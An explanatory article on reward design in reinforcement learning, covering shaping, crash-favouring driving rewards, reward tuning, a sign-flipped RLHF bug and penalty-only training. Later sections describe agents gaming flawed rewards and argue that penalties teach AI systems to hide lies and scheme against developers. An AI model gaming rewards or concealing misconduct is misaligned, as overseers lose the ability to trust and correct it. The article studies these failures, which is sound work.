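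Rewards and punishments may also interact in ways that moving the zero point would not capture. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* reports that people learn more strongly from rewards when punishments occur in the same context. This effect makes people more sensitive to differences between rewards, whereas adding a constant to every reward would leave those differences unchanged.

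### Agents that compare rewards with expectations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used simulations to ask why people keep comparing what they have with what they expected or hoped for. Their agents learned from a weighted sum of the task's reward, its difference from prior expectations and its difference from an aspiration level. In many environments, agents that made these comparisons learned faster and earned more reward than agents that learned from the task's reward alone. They were also less happy, as measured by the combined signal they learned from.

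The researchers attribute much of the benefit to exploration. A high aspiration level makes ordinary outcomes count as negative, so the agent keeps looking for something better. In a task that never ends, a fixed aspiration level is a negative reward offset, which can encourage exploration as high starting estimates do. The comparisons were harmful when they were too strong or when the environment contained many similar options.

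Daswani and Leike (2015) instead define an agent's happiness as its temporal-difference error:

happiness = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Happiness here is the latest reward plus the discounted value of the agent's new situation, minus the value it expected. Suppose an agent receives 10 on every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once it has learned that its situation is worth 100, its happiness is 10 + 90 − 100 = 0. If the reward rises to 11, its happiness is 1 at first but returns to zero as the estimated value approaches 110. An offset therefore has no effect on happiness once the agent has learned to expect it.

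This definition describes how an agent is doing compared with its expectations, not what it aims for. An agent that expects −10 on every step also has a happiness of zero, but its situation is worth −100. If it discovers an exit that ends the task with a reward of 0, taking it gives a happiness of 0 + 0 − (−100) = 100. The agent's happiness had been zero because it expected the penalty, but it still had a strong reason to leave.

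## Specifying objectives with rewards and penalties

An agent that earns a reward only at its goal may take a long time to find the goal, so many designers add smaller rewards for progress. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm did this for an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

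### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with a goal to the right of the last one. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, the move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. A bonus of 3 for moving right raises the reward for that move from −1 to 2. Moving left still has a reward of −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes right and comes back, and it can repeat this forever.

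Potential-based shaping avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential Φ. With γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, moving right adds 3 and moving left subtracts 3. A round trip then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

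The proof shows that the bonus lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same, as it does with a baseline.

Endings need separate care. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the bonuses over an episode of N steps and found that nearly all of them cancel:

return with bonuses = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

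The agent can't change its first state, but it can often choose where and when to finish, so the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. In Grześ's counterexample, one ending gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The bonus gives the worse ending the higher total reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. For the bicycle, a potential of zero at the goal lowers the reward for the last move from 100 to 91. A direct ride from the first position then returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without bonuses.

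A constant offset c corresponds to a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. The potential is zero once the episode has ended, so on the last step the formula gives c/(1 − γ) instead of c. An offset is harmless only if the last step adds this larger amount, which equals the discounted sum of receiving c on that step and forever after in an absorbing end state. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step requires a penalty of 10 on the last step.

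In the earlier robot example with a penalty of 0.1 per step, crashing immediately returned −1 and reaching a goal 80 steps away returned −1.05. Adding a penalty of 10 to both endings changes these returns to −11 for the crash and −5.52 for the goal, so the robot should head for the goal. Without discounting, no finite final penalty is enough.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends choosing rewards whose total has a plain meaning. If every step until the goal gives a reward of -1, the return is the negative of the time taken. If steps towards the goal give 1 and others give 0, the return is the number of steps towards the goal, which again rewards circling. If 1 is subtracted from both rewards, the return becomes the negative of the number of wrong steps. The agent then goes to the goal, but only if the designer was right about which steps lead there.

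### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Published reward functions often contain such mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 added rewards for driving in a particular way, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Eight of the ten papers examined in detail did this, and none of the eight kept these rewards separate from the actual objective. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

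One test compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which the returns could be calculated gave the trip that crashed a higher return.

In Knox's example, a car that makes progress on four steps and then crashes gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, while a parked car gets 0. Subtracting a constant from every reward would not make parking score higher than crashing, because the crash ends the trip while the parked car keeps losing the constant at every step.

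Knox and colleagues' next test asks how much risk a reward function accepts. It finds the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One published reward function gives 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. Leaving out the small time penalty, a car that crashes on one attempt in 11 does as well as a car that never moves. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimates, none of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

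Raising the crash penalty enough to make crashes acceptably rare can stop the agent from learning to drive. If a successful trip earns a reward of 1 and the designer will accept one crash in a million trips, the crash penalty should be about a million. An agent early in training that crashes on one trip in ten would then average about −100,000 per trip, so it would get more reward by staying parked.

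Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the crash penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. But some training software clips every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable, which reduces a crash penalty of one million to 1.

### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Designers usually discover such problems by training an agent and watching what it does, and then they change the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward function this way.

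Booth and colleagues then studied how 30 people trained in reinforcement learning designed rewards for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

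A reward of 1 whenever the agent was fed and 0 otherwise would have matched the score exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants added rewards or penalties for other conditions. For 53 per cent, the best policy under the final reward function was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid.

One participant chose the rewards in the next table, for which the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

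| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The problem is the gaps between the four rewards, not the positive reward for being hungry. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.3 from all four rewards would leave the best policy unchanged. A hungry agent loses 1.3 per step by becoming thirsty, while an agent that isn't thirsty gains only 0.7 per step by eating, so leaving the water is not worth the risk.

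Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how people chose reward values. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a reward to match its rank. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

Participants who designed rewards by trial and error also fitted them to a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. In separate simulations with 5,196 reward functions, the ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8. One function, which gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise, worked well at 0.8 and badly at 0.99. This is probably because values are much larger at 0.99, where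 a reward of −1 on every step adds up to −100, compared with −5 at 0.8.

Language models can now run this loop themselves, writing the reward function as code, training an agent with it and revising the code after looking at the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and finds that high scores can still come from bad behaviour. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

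A more direct check is to compare outcomes before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's preferences. This measure can be misleading if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

Rewards for useful intermediate steps can do serious damage even when they are small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves this for a never-ending task with three states. The agent begins in a waiting state, which gives a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of moving the agent to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 on arrival and on every further step the agent stays there. From there the agent can move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting state.

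Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1 in 15 chance of success. A full round takes 17 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step. The intermediate state gives a negative reward, but its value is 16.8 higher than that of the waiting state because the goal is one step away.

Suppose the designer's reward is 87 per cent true reward and 13 per cent value. Staying in the intermediate state then gives a reward of 1.31 per step, while completing full rounds gives 1.24. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. If the goal gives a reward of 1,000 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 1,000, a weight of just over 0.2 per cent on value is enough to cause this.

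Adding a constant to every reward can't fix the mistake, because both policies run forever and the constant changes their average rewards equally. Potential-based shaping could use the same values safely, because it would reward the agent for entering the intermediate state but not for staying there.

The example is so sensitive because the agent can't return to the goal often but can easily remain in a valuable state that gives little reward. The paper finds a similar pattern in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. When trained on a reward model learned from people, the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

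Learning rewards from people can easily produce this mixture, because people often choose an action for what it will lead to. If they compare single moves from the same state on that basis, the usual fitting method recovers the value plus a constant and doesn't recover the true reward separately. The proof of severe misalignment covers only the three-state task, so it doesn't show how often such misalignment occurs in practice.

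### When the sign is wrong

In all these cases, the reward was at least partly related to what the designer wanted. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a bug that completely reversed the objective. They were training a language model to continue texts in a positive tone, using ratings people gave during training, when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganising the code.

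Such a bug would usually lead to incoherent text, they write. But it also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the model continued to write natural language while seeking the lowest ratings. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a training run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt production.

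Adding a constant to every reward preserves the raters' ranking, and subtracting the group average removes the constant. Subtracting the average can't correct a flipped sign, which reverses the ranking. If raters give a cheerful text 3, a dull one 1 and an explicit one −5, the flipped scores are −3, −1 and 5, and subtracting the average still leaves the explicit text with the highest score. Longer training and better exploration help an agent overcome a poorly chosen constant, but if the sign is flipped, they bring it closer to the worst outcome.

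Designers can check whether a reward ranks outcomes in reverse by scoring a few examples whose correct order is obvious. They should do this for several kinds of task, and not only after changing code, because training data can also cause a reversal. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful comparisons from one subject area reversed a reward model's preferences in seven other areas.

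### When a check can detect only failures

Sometimes one sign of the reward is much more trustworthy than the other. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still contain an error that none of them covers. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*.

Two Qwen models were tested before training. On three sets of programming problems and one set of logic puzzles, every answer that failed the checks was wrong, but so were 20 to 78 per cent of those that passed. When the models checked their own answers to olympiad problems, 96 to 97 per cent of the answers they rejected were wrong, as were 44 to 46 per cent of those they accepted.

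Ordinary GRPO treats every accepted answer as correct. If three answers in a group of 16 are accepted but only one is correct, the two wrong ones get the same positive advantage as the correct one. Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, updates the model only on rejected answers and limits the penalties.

The first limit compares the model with a fixed reference model. The strength of the penalty for an answer is

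2/(1 + (π_ref/π)^β)

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give the answer, and β controls how quickly the penalty fades. The strength is 1 when the two probabilities are equal. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the model has become ten times less likely to give the answer.

The other limit multiplies the penalties by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the penalties shrink to a quarter. If none pass, the model is not updated, because the group provides no evidence that it can produce a better answer.

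The next table compares the results for Qwen3-4B, in per cent. The first column averages all five sets of problems, and the others are for one of them, CodeContests. The scores count only answers that are actually correct. Zhu and colleagues' mixed method gives small rewards and large penalties.

| Training | Average, Pass@16 | CodeContests, Pass@1 | CodeContests, Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 25.0 | 51.1 |
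| GRPO | 48.9 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Mixed | 50.7 | 22.4 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 52.9 | 26.9 | 67.0 |

NOPO also had the highest average with the larger Qwen3-8B, at 52.1 per cent compared with 48.3 for GRPO. With a single attempt, though, GRPO was much better on CodeContests, and on another programming set NOPO did slightly worse than the untrained model. NOPO does better when the model can make many attempts, but this helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right, and a user who has only the same incomplete checks can't always tell.

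The method also needs checks that catch most failures. The programming tests rejected 82 to 91 per cent of wrong answers, but the models rejected only 9 to 13 per cent of their own wrong olympiad answers. NOPO came first in all but one of the ten comparisons, losing to GRPO on the olympiad problems with the 8B model.

Like other penalty-only training, NOPO doesn't stop wrong answers that pass from becoming more likely along with right ones. Its first update has the same average effect as rewarding only passes, apart from the weight it gives each problem. But no individual update strengthens a passing answer just because the model happened to sample it, so the model is less likely to settle on a lucky shortcut.

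### How an agent can escape a penalty

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty discourages certain behaviour without specifying what the agent should do instead. In their experiments, the model had to write an answer to every problem. An agent with more freedom may find an easier way to avoid penalties than doing the task well.

An agent that receives only penalties may do nothing. For example, a self-driving car may stay parked because it would probably crash if it drove. The agent may also end the task early, as agents with termination bias do. A language model penalised only for detected errors might learn to write vague answers that contain little to check.

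The agent may also learn to hide what it does. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on rewards for future AI systems, points out that a learning algorithm can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a lie gains a reward of 1, detection brings a penalty of 10, and the designer detects half of all lies. The expected reward for lying is then 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. If the agent finds a way to lower the detection rate to 5 per cent, the expected reward rises to +0.5. A penalty of 100 would make it negative again, but would also increase how much the agent gains from better concealment.

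The essay goes further and argues that rewards based only on visible behaviour will eventually produce AI systems that scheme against their developers. The argument is based on reasoning about how such systems would learn, not on experiments. The detection problem also arises with positive-only rewards. A reward of 1 when no lie is detected and 0 otherwise creates the same gap as rewards of 0 and −1, so the agent gains just as much from concealment.

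### Checking a small reward function

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to a desk 20 steps away. The designer's first draft of the reward function gives 1 for each step towards the desk, 0 for any other step, 10 for a delivery and −5 for a collision. An episode ends with a delivery, with a collision or after 200 steps, and there is no discounting. The designer wants quick deliveries and considers a collision much worse than no delivery. The table shows the total reward for several outcomes under the first draft and three revisions.

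| Outcome | First draft | Progress bonus repaid | Time charge added | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers in 20 steps | 30 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Declines the job | – | – | – | 0 |
| Stands still for 200 steps | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Steps back and forth for 200 steps | 100 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Collides on step 11 | 5 | −5 | −6.1 | −8,001.1 |

Under the first draft, a robot that collides after ten steps of progress earns a higher total than one that stands still. Stepping back and forth earns more than a prompt delivery, and the robot could earn even more, 120, if it did this for 180 steps before delivering the parcel.

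The designer can fix both problems by turning the progress bonus into a potential. Each step away from the desk now subtracts 1, and the last step of every episode subtracts whatever progress bonus remains, even if the episode stops at the time limit. The bonus adds up to zero for every outcome, so the total rewards now rank the outcomes correctly. But the robot gets 10 however late it delivers, so the designer adds a penalty of 0.1 per step.

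**Inaction.** The time charge gives standing still a total penalty of 20, so colliding is again better than standing still. The designer therefore lets the robot decline a job for a reward of 0 and raises the collision penalty to 8,000. The robot should now accept this job only if its risk of a collision is below about 1 in 1,000. An untrained robot will not meet that standard, so the designer can train it in simulation first and raise the penalty gradually. The robot should also decline any job that takes more than 100 steps, because the time charge would exceed the reward for delivery, and the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

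Suppose the collision sensor never gives a false alarm but covers only the front of the robot. A route that saves five steps by scraping a shelf with the robot's back then earns 0.5 more reward. Raising the collision penalty doesn't help, because the sensor doesn't detect the scrape. The designer needs another sensor or regular inspections.

Suppose also that the scanner at the desk sometimes records a delivery while the robot is still holding the parcel. If the designer stopped rewarding deliveries and used only penalties, as NOPO does, the robot would decline every job, because declining scores 0 and every other outcome has a negative total. A penalty of 10 for declining would make both real deliveries and false scans worthwhile again. To reward only real deliveries, the designer needs a better check, such as asking the recipient to confirm that the parcel has arrived.
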